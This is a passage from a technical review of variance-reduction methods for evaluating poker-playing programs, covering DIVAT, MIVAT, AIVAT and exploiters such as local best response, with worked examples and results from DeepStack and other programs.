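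The reference strategy bets according to the strength of the cards. If one player's hand is stronger than 70% of possible hands and the other's is stronger than 90%, the first player bets, the second raises and the first calls, so each puts in two bets on that round. Calculating the value of a position before the public cards appear could take over an hour, so the researchers calculated those values once and stored them. The rest of the analysis took about 0.4 seconds per hand on the computers of the time.

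Zinkevich and colleagues tested DIVAT on a match that was, in effect, an exploiter evaluation. A human expert played 10,000 hands against a program, using a fixed strategy that he knew from experience would beat it. DIVAT reduced the standard deviation of his winnings from 5.5 to 2.0 small bets per hand (in limit poker, one small bet usually equals one big blind), which cut the number of hands needed for the same accuracy by a factor of 7.2. After 500 hands, a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.23 on the uncorrected winnings and below 0.0001 with the DIVAT correction. In 70,000 hands of the program against itself, DIVAT cut the number of hands needed by a factor of 5.7.

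DIVAT also changed the interpretation of the 2007 Polaris match, which the professionals had won by two sessions to one on chips. *A General Framework for Reducing Variance in Agent Evaluation* (White, 2010) reports that none of the raw results was statistically significant. Using DIVAT, duplicate dealing and importance sampling, the Alberta group counted two wins for the program and two sessions too close to call.

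### MIVAT: values learned from past hands

A hand-written strategy for limit poker doesn't work in other games, and writing a new one takes expert knowledge. White and Bowling's method, MIVAT (the Informed Value Assessment Tool), replaces the hand-written strategy with a formula learned from records of earlier play.

The value in MIVAT is a weighted sum of features, numbers that describe the cards and the pot. One is hand strength, the probability of beating a single random hand, averaged over the public cards still to come. Another is pot equity, the probability that a player wins the pot if nobody else folds. The researchers multiplied these by the size of the pot, because the same advantage is worth more in a bigger pot. Pot equity depends on both players' private cards. The evaluator may use them because it calculates the correction after the hand, when neither player can benefit from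 seeing them.

To choose the weights, take each feature in turn and add up, over the chance events in a hand, its value after the event minus its expected value before. Call this total A. With a single feature of weight θ, the corrected result is X − θA. Since A averages zero, this is a control variate, and the weight that minimises the variance is

θ = Cov(X, A) / Var(A)

which is the best c from before. With several features, the best weights are those of an ordinary linear regression of the winnings on the totals. White and Bowling calculated them from 450,000 hands of two-player poker and measured the variance on 50,000 others.

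White shows with an example that the weights that best predict the final result are not always the ones that minimise variance. A player receives a king and wins 4, or receives a queen and loses 1. The only feature is 2 for a king and −1 for a queen. The weight that predicts best is 9/5, which gives values of 3.6 and −1.8. These differ by 5.4, while the true results differ by 5, so the corrected results still vary, at 1.3 and 1.7. A weight of 5/3 gives values of 3.33 and −1.67, which are worse predictions overall but differ by exactly 5. Both corrected results are then 1.5, and the variance is zero. In White's no-limit data, the choice made only a modest difference, with standard deviations of 31.4 for minimising variance and 32.9 for predicting the winnings.

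How much a learned value function reduces variance also depends on the matches it was trained on. In limit matches between one program and a range of human players, a function trained on similar matches gave a standard deviation of 2.17, compared with 2.25 for one trained on matches between programs. The second function would need about 8% more hands for the same precision. The loss could be larger for an exploiter that plays unlike any ordinary player. To reduce it, the evaluator can train the value function on preliminary hands between the exploiter and the victim, and leave those hands out of the final estimate.

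### Baselines: letting other players supply the comparison

*Baseline* (Davidson, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) returned to something closer to Wolfe's idea. Competent programs play each other with the cards from the original hand, and their result serves as the control variate. If the program in the exploiter's seat wins a lot, the cards were probably good. This method needs neither a hand-written value for each position nor a set of features.

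The control variate must have a known average. Self-play meets this requirement because a program that alternates seats against itself breaks even on average. If the original hand ended before all the public cards were dealt, the evaluator can draw the missing ones at random, because no decision in that hand could have depended on them.

For games without competent programs, Davidson built a second version that searches records of earlier play for examples similar to the one being evaluated. He reports that both versions were competitive with the best existing methods in several kinds of poker.

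A baseline makes one correction for the whole hand, but the stand-in players may bet very differently from the real ones. If the real players fold early but the stand-ins play the same cards for 200 big blinds each, the correction adds a large amount of irrelevant luck. Setting c below 1 reduces this effect but also weakens the correction on hands where the stand-ins are a good comparison. DIVAT and MIVAT follow the actual betting, so when the pot is small, they make only a small correction for the cards that come afterward.

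### How many hands the correction saves

White and Bowling measured their largest reduction in two-player limit poker, where the standard deviation fell by 62%, from 5.669 to 2.169. The number of hands needed for a given precision scales with the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by a factor of (5.669/2.169)² ≈ 6.8. The table also includes the other games and White's results from a year later, which used more elaborate features.

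| Game | Cut in SD, White and Bowling | Hands saved | Cut in SD, White | Hands saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit | 62% | 6.8 times | 62% | 6.8 times |
| Two-player no-limit | 23% | 1.7 times | 29% | 2.0 times |
| Three-player limit | not tested | – | 37% | 2.5 times |
| Six-player limit | 18% | 1.5 times | 25% | 1.8 times |

These percentages come from the measured standard deviations. The 2009 paper rounds the no-limit figure to 25% and the six-player figure to 20%. It calls the six-player figure a reduction in variance, but 20% is the reduction in standard deviation, and the variance fell by a third.

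The version of MIVAT that achieved the 62% reduction used DIVAT's value as one of its features. Without that feature, the reduction on the same hands was 58%, slightly less than the 61% that DIVAT achieved alone. For limit poker, the learned formula roughly matched the expert's strategy, and combining the two worked best.

All of these results assume that the evaluator sees both players' cards, even when someone folds. This is easy to arrange when two programs play, but records of human games often omit the folded cards. Using only one player's cards, White cut the standard deviation in two-player limit by 18%. To evaluate its opponents during play, Polaris applied the full correction when both hands were shown and used the plain winnings otherwise. White points out that this estimate is biased. Whether a hand reaches a showdown depends partly on the cards, so the corrections no longer average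 zero among the hands that receive them.

### Why no-limit gains less than limit

The 18% reduction in standard deviation that Burch and colleagues measured in no-limit self-play also came from MIVAT. In the earlier example of a ±50 mbb/h interval, it lowers the number of hands required from 259,000 to about 174,000. This is useful, but MIVAT reduces variance much more in limit poker.

Under the control-variate formula, a 62% cut in standard deviation requires a correlation of about 0.92 between the winnings and the correction, while a 23% cut requires only 0.64. One reason for the gap is that limit poker keeps the pot size within a narrow range, so the value of a good card is fairly predictable when it appears. In no-limit, the same card may win 3 big blinds or 200, depending on bets the players have not yet made.

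White and Bowling suggest two explanations of their own. The players' strategies may be inherently more variable, or the features may be too crude, since they describe the cards in detail but include little about the betting. White tested the second explanation by fitting separate weights for seven ranges of pot size and allowing products of three features, which raised the reduction from 23% to 29%. She chose those ranges after trying many others, so part of the improvement may be luck, but crude features probably account for some of the gap. They also matter in six-player poker, where the researchers left out pot equity because it took too long to compute.

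Better features cannot remove the variance that comes from the players' decisions. In the small game, even exact values left a variance of 4, all from the exploiter's random choice between betting and checking. In no-limit poker, Claudico also made a costly mistake when it misread a raise. Neither DIVAT nor MIVAT would correct for that loss, because no card caused it.

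## AIVAT: correcting for the players' random choices as well

Good poker players choose some of their actions at random, because an opponent could profit from predicting their bluffs. AIVAT, the Action-Informed Value Assessment Tool, reduces the resulting noise when the evaluator knows at least one player's strategy. Burch and colleagues created it by extending MIVAT with a correction at each of the known player's decisions and an average over all the private cards that player could have held.

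### Corrections at a known player's decisions

AIVAT corrects for the known player's decisions with the same formula it uses for deals, but with the player's action probabilities in place of the card probabilities.

In the high/low game, correcting for the deal turned the four results into 3, −1, 2 and −2. Suppose the value function also rates a bet 4 chips higher than a check on either deal. The exploiter bets half the time, so the average value is 2 chips below that of a bet and 2 above that of a check. The correction therefore subtracts 2 after a bet and adds 2 after a check.

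| Deal | Action | After correcting for the deal | Correction for the action | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Bet | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| High | Check | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| Low | Bet | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Low | Check | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The average is still 0.5, but the variance is now 0.25, compared with 4.25 after correcting for the deal alone and 10.25 with no correction. An evaluator using the uncorrected results would need 41 times as many games for the same precision. The remaining 0.25 arises because the value function puts the two deals 4 chips apart when the true difference is 5. With exact values, every game would score 0.5 and the variance would be zero.

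Errors in the probabilities bias the average, even though errors in the values do not. Suppose the exploiter bets 70% of the time while the evaluator assumes 50%. The correction for the action then averages 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.8, so the exploiter's corrected results average 0.5 instead of its true average of 1.3. If the exploiter bets only 30% of the time, the same assumption raises the corrected average from −0.3 to 0.5, and a losing exploiter appears to win. An evaluator who does not know a player's probabilities should therefore make no corrections at that player's decisions.

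### Imaginary observations

The opponent cannot see the known player's private cards, so it would have acted with the same probabilities if that player had held different cards and made the same bets. Combined with the known player's strategy, one observed hand therefore also gives information about many hands that did not take place. Burch and colleagues call these imaginary observations. The technique is a form of importance sampling, which the Alberta group had already used to analyse the Polaris match.

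A small card game shows how it works. Each player puts one chip into the pot. The victim always has a middle card, and the exploiter receives a high or a low card with equal chance. If the exploiter checks, the players compare cards; if it bets one more chip, the victim calls or folds. The exploiter always bets with a high card and bluffs with a low card a third of the time.

Suppose the exploiter bets and the victim calls. The exploiter had a 1/2 chance of receiving a high card and betting, and a 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 chance of receiving a low card and betting. Three quarters of its bets therefore come from high cards. With a high card it wins 2 chips and with a low card it loses 2, so the average is

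3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1

The evaluator records 1 chip, whichever card the exploiter held. If the victim folds, the exploiter wins 1 chip with either card, so the average is again 1. If the exploiter checks, it must have a low card and loses 1 chip.

Hold'em has far more possibilities to average over. At a showdown, the five public cards and the victim's two private cards are known, so the exploiter could hold any of 990 two-card hands.

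### The base value and the correction in symbols

To write this down generally, take a finished hand and keep the betting, the public cards and the opponent's private cards as they were. For each private hand c that the known player could have held, let w(c) be the probability that the known player receives c and then makes the choices it made, multiplied by the probabilities of the other cards dealt. Let x(c) be the known player's result with that hand. The base value is

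base value = Σ w(c) × x(c) / Σ w(c)

where each sum runs over all the possible hands c. The opponent's own action probabilities do not appear. They would multiply every term above and below the line by the same number, so they cancel.

The corrections use the same kind of average at each earlier point in the hand where the known player acted or the dealer dealt a card. At such a point, w(c) covers only what has happened so far. Write w(c, a) for w(c) multiplied by the probability that action a comes next when the known player has c, and u(c, a) for the value function's estimate after that action. Then

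P(a) = Σ w(c, a) / Σ w(c)

is the overall probability of action a, and

V(a) = Σ w(c, a) × u(c, a) / Σ w(c, a)

is the average value after it. The second average gives more weight to the hands that are more likely to take action a. If o is the action that actually followed, the correction is

correction = Σ P(a) × V(a) − V(o)

where the sum runs over all the possible actions. The AIVAT result for the hand is the base value plus all the corrections. For a deal of public cards, a stands for the cards that might come and the formula is the same.

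In the small card game, suppose the evaluator guesses that the victim calls half the time. A bet is then worth 1.5 chips with a high card and −0.5 with a low one, so V(bet) = 3/4 × 1.5 − 1/4 × 0.5 = 1. A check is worth −1. The exploiter bets two thirds of the time, so the average before its decision is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The correction is 1/3 − 1 = −2/3 after a bet and 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 after a check. Adding it to the base values of 1 and −1 gives 1/3 in every game. The uncorrected winnings have a variance of 1.89 if the victim does call half the time.

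The base value leaves out imaginary observations of endings that the known player turned down, such as folding to a bet that it called, because AIVAT's corrections already cover those choices. Counting them again in the base value would not bias the estimate, but Burch and colleagues point out that it would increase the variance when the values are good.

AIVAT also differs slightly from averaging MIVAT results over imaginary hands. Suppose the jack of hearts appears as a public card. The known player cannot have held it, so the base value excludes every hand containing it. But before the card appeared, the known player might have had it, so AIVAT includes those hands in the average at that point. Averaging MIVAT results would leave them out from the start.

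### Why each correction averages zero

Choose any point in the game at which AIVAT makes a correction. Let q be the probability that the opponent makes the choices leading there. The opponent sees the same thing whichever hand the known player has, so q is the same for every c. The probability of reaching this point and then seeing action a is

q × Σ w(c, a)

which equals q × W × P(a), where W stands for Σ w(c). Write M for the average Σ P(a) × V(a), so that the correction after action a is M − V(a). Weighting each correction by its probability and adding them up gives

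q × W × Σ P(a) × (M − V(a)) = q × W × (M − M) = 0

because the probabilities P(a) add up to 1. This holds at every point, so the sum of all the corrections averages zero too. The base value has the right average because it replaces each result with the average over the hands that could have produced the same observation.

The proof holds for any values u(c, a), however poor, as long as the evaluator fixed them before seeing the hands. It also requires q to be the same for every private hand. A program that takes longer to act with strong cards could break this condition, because an attentive opponent might respond to the delay.

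This proof means that an exploiter's corrected average estimates the same quantity as its uncorrected one. Burch and colleagues stress that a player cannot raise its expected score by adapting its play to an unbiased estimator. So a lower confidence bound calculated from AIVAT results is still a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

### Leduc hold'em: what good and bad values do

Burch and colleagues first tested AIVAT on Leduc hold'em, a poker game made for research. Each player puts in 1 chip and receives one card. After a round of betting, one public card appears and a second round follows. Bets are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second. The game is small enough to solve, so they could calculate an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. They used the average winnings from equilibrium play as the value function.

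The equilibrium strategy played 100,000 games against itself in one experiment and 100,000 games against an opponent that called or raised at random in the other.

| Method | SD in self-play (chips) | SD against the random opponent (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 3.513 | 5.761 |
| MIVAT | 2.327 | 4.412 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 1.928 | 4.295 |
| AIVAT, equilibrium player known | 0.00643 | 1.437 |
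| AIVAT, both players known | 0.00377 | 1.782 |
| AIVAT, only the random player known | – | 2.983 |

In self-play, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation using only one player's strategy. Burch and colleagues found this surprising because AIVAT did not correct for the other player's random choices. The small card game suggests an explanation. The exploiter bluffed exactly often enough that the victim lost the same amount on average by calling or folding. In an equilibrium, all the actions a player mixes between have the same expected value against the other player's strategy. Once AIVAT has averaged over the known player's cards, the opponent's choice among those actions adds almost no noise.

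With the one known player, the estimate was −0.00009 chips when the true average was zero. The estimate is so precise that this error is over four standard errors. Rounding in the stored strategy may have caused it, but it is too small to matter in practice.

The random opponent is the more useful test for exploiters, because the value estimates assumed an opponent that plays well. Using the equilibrium player's strategy, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 5.761 to 1.437, so the same precision required 16 times fewer games. MIVAT reduced the number of games by a factor of only 1.7. All the estimates came within 1.3 standard errors of the true average, 0.69358 chips per game, so assuming a good opponent did not noticeably bias them.

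Adding the random player's strategy raised the standard deviation from 1.437 to 1.782, probably because the extra corrections relied on values for equilibrium play, which are a poor guide to what happens after a random raise. This Leduc result is an exception to Kim and Sandholm's claim that AIVAT becomes more powerful as the evaluator knows more players' strategies, though the claim is reasonable when the values are good. An evaluator can use preliminary hands to decide whether corrections at the victim's decisions help, and then keep to that choice in the final test.

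Li and colleagues directly checked the zero-variance claim in the same game. When they used exact values and corrected for every deal and decision, the estimate from each of 200 hands matched the true average to within 10⁻¹⁵ chips.

### No-limit hold'em: ten times fewer hands

Burch and colleagues could not calculate equilibrium values for no-limit hold'em, so they solved a much smaller version of the game, with 8 million decision situations, and used its values for the full game. Most card situations were indistinguishable in this version, so the values were rough. In one experiment the resulting program played itself, and in the other it played a much stronger program. Each experiment lasted a million hands, and in both the evaluator knew only the weaker program's strategy.

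| Method | SD in self-play (chips) | Hands saved | SD against the stronger program (chips) | Hands saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 25.962 | – | 26.308 | – |
| MIVAT | 21.293 | 1.5 times | 21.546 | 1.5 times |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 16.073 | 2.6 times | 16.051 | 2.7 times |
| AIVAT | 8.095 | 10.3 times | 8.301 | 10.0 times |

AIVAT reduced the standard deviation in self-play from 12.98 to 4.05 big blinds (one big blind was 2 chips). A 95% interval of ±50 mbb/h would take about 25,000 hands instead of 259,000. Against the stronger program, the estimated loss was 55 ± 8 mbb/h with AIVAT and 50 ± 26 mbb/h without it.

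Changing the opponent mattered far less here than in Leduc. The stronger program was still designed to play an equilibrium, so its hands probably resembled the self-play that produced the values. A player that calls and raises at random departs much further from that self-play, and an exploiter may too.

The 2018 version of the paper keeps the formulas, the proof and these results but omits the stack size. It calls the format "Doyle's game", a name it also uses for matches with stacks of 200 big blinds. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* confirms that the program experiments used stacks of 100 big blinds.

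### DeepStack against professional players

The main addition in 2018 was an analysis of DeepStack's matches against 33 professionals, with DeepStack as the known player. Whenever DeepStack acts, it calculates action probabilities for every private hand it could have and the value of each hand the opponent could have. AIVAT needs both, so DeepStack's ordinary calculations supplied most of what the evaluators required.

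Over all 44,852 hands, DeepStack's estimated win rate was 492 ± 220 mbb/h from chips won and 486 ± 40 mbb/h with AIVAT. Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, which corresponds to 44 times fewer hands for the same precision. The published intervals differ in width by a factor of 220/40 = 5.5, which implies a slightly smaller cut of 82%, or about 30 times fewer hands.

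According to the paper's abstract, AIVAT enabled the first statistically significant victory by a program over professionals in no-limit hold'em. The overall result was significant even without AIVAT, at more than four standard errors above zero. AIVAT mattered more for individual players. Among the eleven who completed 3,000 hands, the 95% interval excluded zero for four using chips alone and for ten using AIVAT.

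| Player | DeepStack's win rate from chips (mbb/h) | With AIVAT (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Prakshat Shrimankar | 174 ± 667 | 139 ± 97 |
| Kaishi Sun | 5 ± 729 | 363 ± 116 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2144 ± 1019 | 1009 ± 184 |

The organisers also used AIVAT to award the prizes (Moravčík et al.). Lesnoy won chips from DeepStack and had the second-best chip result of the players who finished, but AIVAT ranked him eighth because, by its estimate, his winnings were due to luck. Shrimankar lost chips but came third by AIVAT. Their AIVAT estimates differ by about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain why Shrimankar ranked above Lesnoy.

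Very short matches remain a problem even with AIVAT. For the player who stopped after 76 hands, the corrected interval had a half-width of only 136 mbb/h. The standard deviation of all players' corrected hands together, about 4.3 big blinds, would give a half-width of over 970 mbb/h for the same number of hands.

The individual results also hint that AIVAT narrows the interval less when an opponent plays badly. It narrowed the interval by a factor of 4.5 to 5.5 for the three finishers who lost the most, and by a factor of 4.7 to 6.9 for the other eight. Eleven players are too few to be sure, but a smaller reduction would make sense if DeepStack's values, which assume good play from both sides, fit the biggest losers less well.

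### Wins and losses instead of chips

AIVAT also works when the result is a win or a loss. DeepStack played 28 "freezeout" matches, in which players keep their stacks from hand to hand until one has all the chips. It won 14 and lost 14, so the ordinary estimate of its probability of winning was 0.5 ± 0.2. With AIVAT, the estimate was 0.59 ± 0.018.

Burch and colleagues used a simple value function, a player's share of all the chips on the table. A player with 15,000 of 20,000 chips has an estimated 75% chance of winning. When chance events or DeepStack's own random choices changed this estimate, the corrections offset the change. The two results are compatible, since 0.59 is well inside the wider interval. The narrower interval still rests on 28 observations, so its stated coverage depends on how well a normal approximation works for such a small sample.

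### Which probabilities an exploiter evaluation can use

An evaluator who trained the exploiter can usually read its action probabilities from the program, but can get the victim's only if they can query its strategy. Some exploiters, such as Lisý and Bowling's, need the victim's probabilities to choose their own moves, so the evaluator already has them. Others learn from play alone and don't need them.

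The loss of precision can be large when the evaluated player's action probabilities are missing. Kim and Sandholm analysed 10,000 hands involving Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, without access to its action probabilities, so they could correct only for the cards. Their standard error was 85 mbb/h, hardly lower than the 88 for the uncorrected results. Pluribus's creators had its probabilities, and their AIVAT analysis gave a standard error of 25. The two analyses also used different value functions, so the probabilities may not account for the whole difference.

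How much AIVAT adds to MIVAT also depends on whether the exploiter randomises. A deterministic exploiter always takes the same action in the same situation, so it has no action noise to remove. AIVAT's corrections for those actions can still be nonzero, because AIVAT averages over private cards and an action shows which cards are likely. But these corrections remove the luck of the exploiter's deal, which MIVAT would already remove if its values were exact. Deterministic exploiters are common, because there is always a best response to a fixed victim that never randomises.

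The victim's random choices then become the main source of noise left after correcting for the cards. Claudico, for example, misreads a raise about 3% of the time. Suppose each misreading costs it 100 big blinds on average. If the evaluator knows this probability and has accurate values, the correction subtracts 97 big blinds from the exploiter's result when the misreading happens and adds 3 when it does not. Either way, the exploiter gets credit for an average gain of 3 big blinds from the weakness, however many misreadings happen in the match.

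### A value function that fits the exploiter

In practice, accurate values are hardest to find in these positions. A program that misreads the pot after an unusual raise will also misjudge its chances there, so values from its own self-play would miss much of the loss. More generally, exploiters win by steering the game into positions that the victim handles badly and that two strong players would rarely reach, where self-play values are least reliable.

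In the small card game, suppose the victim calls 90% of bets. The best response is to bet every high card and never bluff, which wins 0.45 chips per game, compared with 0.33 for the earlier strategy. The uncorrected variance is about 2.15. AIVAT lowers it to 0.085 if the value function is still based on the victim calling half the time, and to 0.045 if it is based on the true 90%. The wrong assumption therefore almost doubles the number of games needed. The remaining 0.045 comes from the victim's choice between calling and folding, and an evaluator who knew the victim's probabilities could remove that too.

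Li and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong opponent model in Leduc hold'em, using a simpler version of AIVAT that does not average over private hands. The standard deviation was 3.97 chips without correction, 1.80 with values from a mistaken model of the opponent, and 1.40 with exact values. Using the mistaken model reduced the number of games needed by a factor of almost five, but required about 65% more games than using exact values.

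For many exploiters trained by reinforcement learning, the value network from training is a natural alternative. It learns to predict how much the exploiter will win from each position against this particular victim, which is what AIVAT needs. DeepStack is the closest precedent. Moravčík and colleagues trained its networks before the match on millions of randomly generated poker situations, so the evaluation hands did not influence them. Those networks predict results between two strong players, however, whereas an exploiter's network would reflect the victim's mistakes.

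An evaluator who uses the exploiter's network should freeze it before the first test hand. (Li and colleagues allow updates between hands under conditions that a later section explains.) The network should also estimate values for actions the exploiter did not take. Its estimates may be poor for actions the exploiter rarely tries, but those errors add little variance. If the value of one action is wrong by e, the exploiter takes that action with probability p, and all the other values are exact, the error adds p(1 − p)e² to the variance. An error of 10 big blinds adds 25 squared big blinds if the exploiter takes the action half the time, but only about 1 if it takes the action 1% of the time.

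A network trained to choose the exploiter's moves also cannot account for unusually good or bad cards in the victim's hand, because its input normally includes only the exploiter's own cards. The evaluator can avoid this limitation by training a separate value network on preliminary games, with both players' cards as input.

### The cost of knowing every private hand

The full form of AIVAT needs the known player's action probabilities at every decision, for every private hand it could have had. Once the evaluator excludes the opponent's two cards, there are 1,225 such hands before any public cards appear and 990 after all five are dealt. A small neural network can process them in one batch, and DeepStack already calculates the probabilities for all of them when it acts. A program that searches separately for each hand would have to repeat its search about a thousand times per decision.

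This would be very expensive for agents built on large language models. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests such agents, reports inference costs of $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands played. Repeating the decisions for about a thousand private hands would raise the cost of each evaluated hand to roughly $70 to $300. These tests instead use the benchmark's fixed opponent as the known player, a near-equilibrium program run by the poker company GTO Wizard. *PokerSkill* estimates that AIVAT reduces the variance about 30 times, so that 5,000 hands are as informative as 150,000 without it. Li and colleagues found a median reduction of 54 times across 15 runs on this platform, ranging from 24 to 86.

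*PokerSkill* describes the corrections as applying at decisions where "the reference policy's expected values are known". An unbiased estimate instead requires the evaluator to know the probabilities of the actions. The benchmark's values may be excellent at the language model's decisions too, but subtracting them there would remove some of the effect of the model's skill or mistakes.

Search can also hide a victim's probabilities completely, because a program may run a randomised search and return only the chosen move. If the evaluator can restore the position and rerun the search with new random numbers, the share of runs that choose each move estimates its probability. In the simpler version that corrects only for the hand the player actually held, these estimates do not introduce bias, because the correction uses each probability as a plain multiplier and independent errors average out.

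This no longer holds in the full version, because it multiplies probabilities from several decisions and divides by their sum. Errors in the estimates can then bias the result, especially when the program rarely chooses the moves in question and only a few runs include them. An evaluator who can run only a few repeated searches is safer using the simpler version, or correcting only for the exploiter's choices and the cards.

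## Local best response and learned best responses: exploiters tested on poker programs

AIVAT and the other corrections make the estimate of an exploiter's average winnings more precise. The better the exploiter plays, the closer that average comes to the victim's exploitability. Poker researchers have relied mainly on two exploiters. Local best response (LBR), which Lisý and Bowling introduced in 2016, looks one action ahead and uses a simple rule for the rest of the hand. Approximate best response, which Timbers and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a neural network against the victim. Tests on victims of known exploitability show how far each exploiter's winnings fall short of it.

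### How local best response chooses an action

LBR has access to the victim's action probabilities but not its cards, so it keeps a probability for every private hand the victim could hold. At the start, all 1,225 hands that don't include LBR's own two cards are equally likely. After each action by the victim, LBR multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the victim would take that action with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the victim would raise 90% of the time with one hand and 10% of the time with another, a raise multiplies the ratio of the first hand's probability to the second's by nine.

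To choose its own action, LBR assumes that both players will only check or call afterward. Let w be its probability of winning the showdown, averaged over the victim's possible hands and all the public cards still to come. If calling costs c chips, then

value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × c

A bet may also make the victim fold. Let f be the probability that it folds to a bet of b chips, and let w′ be LBR's probability of winning against the hands that stay in. Then

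value of betting = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (c + b)]

LBR calculates this for each bet size on a fixed list and takes the action with the highest value. If no value is above zero, it folds.

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, the victim has checked, and LBR would win 40% of showdowns. Checking is worth 4 big blinds. If LBR bet 10, the victim would fold 60% of its hands, and LBR would win 25% of the time against the rest. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 big blinds, so LBR bets.

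LBR needs no training, but it has to query the victim's strategy again for every bet it evaluates. If the victim calculates its strategy during play, for all its possible hands at once, evaluating n bet sizes makes each hand take roughly n + 1 times as long to play.

### Results against the competition programs

Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's program, along with Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in the 2016 competition. Each result comes from 50,000 deals played from both seats, or 100,000 hands. Besides duplicate dealing, they averaged over the private hands the victim could have held. Together, the two techniques narrowed the intervals by only about 20%, the same as playing 1.6 times as many hands.

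The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/h with 95% intervals and includes Moravčík and colleagues' later results against DeepStack. "Four actions" means fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. "Late" means LBR could only check or call in the first two betting rounds.

| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 | −428 ± 87 |
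| Four actions, late | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 | – |
| 56 bet sizes, late | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 | −775 ± 255 |

Against the 2013 Hyperborean, LBR won eight times as much when it had to wait before betting. An evaluator who tried only 56 bet sizes from the first round would have reported 619 ± 117, an interval that ends more than 4,000 mbb/h below what the same victim lost to the patient version. (Reporting the best of several settings biases the result upward, but the sampling errors here are small beside these differences.)

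Betting early can make the victim fold before it has put much into the pot. It also commits LBR's chips before all the cards are known, as Lisý and Bowling demonstrated with a victim that always calls. The best response to this victim waits for the last public card and then goes all-in if its chance of winning is above one half. This happens in half of the hands, and its chance of winning them averages three quarters. With stacks of 200 big blinds, it therefore wins about

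1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

LBR went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, even when later cards could still reverse the result. It won 34.0 ± 0.5 big blinds per hand when it could bet in every round, and 49.0 ± 0.4 when it had to wait until the third round to bet.

Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable program in their experiments, but it may have a weakness LBR missed. Ordinary match results would not have revealed the weaknesses LBR found, since the three best programs of 2016 finished within 24 mbb/h of each other.

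### The result against DeepStack

LBR lost to DeepStack in all three settings in the table. It also lost in a fourth, where it could use the 56 bet sizes only after the first three public cards (−602 ± 214). For the setting with four actions, Moravčík and colleagues used 10,000 hands, a tenth as many as Lisý and Bowling. Narrowing the interval to ±50 mbb/h would have taken about 192,000 hands, but a negative average gives no useful bound even with a narrower interval.

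Moravčík and colleagues also varied the number of bet sizes DeepStack considered, to see whether this changed LBR's results. LBR lost between 383 and 479 mbb/h, with a margin of error of about 217 each time, so the test could not identify the best set of bets.

The paper's main table lists the largest LBR result for each program without a confidence interval. It enters 0 for DeepStack, with a note that LBR found no positive lower bound. That zero is not an estimate of DeepStack's exploitability, because LBR can fail to beat a program that is exploitable. LBR also lost to the Full Cards bot when it used only the bot's four planned actions, but won heavily from it with other bet sizes.

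DeepStack beat LBR by 775 ± 255 mbb/h when LBR had 56 bet sizes, the test where Full Cards failed. This is some evidence that DeepStack handles unfamiliar bets better. Moravčík and colleagues leave open whether DeepStack is much less exploitable than earlier programs or LBR looks too few moves ahead to find its weaknesses.

LBR's best setting for one victim can be its worst for another. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020) describes a poker program trained with the same four actions. The program beat the late-betting version of LBR by 867 ± 87 mbb/h, while Timbers and colleagues cite a win of 46 mbb/h as LBR's best result against it. LBR did best against this program when it could only fold or call. Against Slumbot, that setting won about an eighth as much as late betting with four actions. None of these tests used bets that the program hadn't trained on, the kind that Full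 Cards lost most to.

### Learning the rest of the hand

LBR's assumption that betting stops after its next action makes it fast but also causes many of its mistakes. Timbers and colleagues replace this assumption with a neural network that learns how much the exploiter can win from each position against the particular victim. Before each of its moves, their exploiter:

1. calculates the probabilities of the victim's possible hands, as LBR does
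2. draws one of those hands and simulates some of the moves ahead, using the victim's real action probabilities at the victim's turns
3. estimates the value of the position where the simulation stops, using the network
4. repeats this many times, spending more simulations on the moves that look promising, and chooses a move based on how often the search tried it

After each game, the network learns from the result and from the moves the search preferred. If the exploiter can see only the victim's chosen moves, it can search against a model trained to imitate the victim. Errors in this model weaken the exploiter, but its average winnings are still a lower bound on exploitability as long as it plays the scored games against the real victim.

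Learning a best response takes far more computing power than local best response (LBR). Each experiment used roughly 128 specialised chips to play games and four more to train the network. Timbers and colleagues usually report the average over the last five updates of the network, which avoids the bias of picking the best one.

### Tests where the best response is known

In Leduc hold'em, a player that chooses every action at random has a NashConv (the best response's total winnings across both seats) of 4.74 chips. The 2020 version of the learned exploiter reached 4.72 chips when it stored its values in a table and 4.07 when a network estimated them. The 2022 version reached 98% of the true value with a network.

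Limit hold'em is much larger, with 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. Visiting each one would take about ten years at three billion states per second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) made it possible to compute exact best responses in this game, using a method that follows only the public cards and the betting. At each point, the method keeps a list of probabilities for the victim's possible hands and calculates the values of all the exploiter's hands together. It therefore queries the victim's strategy once where the older method would repeat the query up to 1,326 times. Johanson and colleagues measured over three dozen strategies this way, using ten years of processor time in total.

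The following table shows how close the two exploiters came against very simple players, in big blinds of NashConv.
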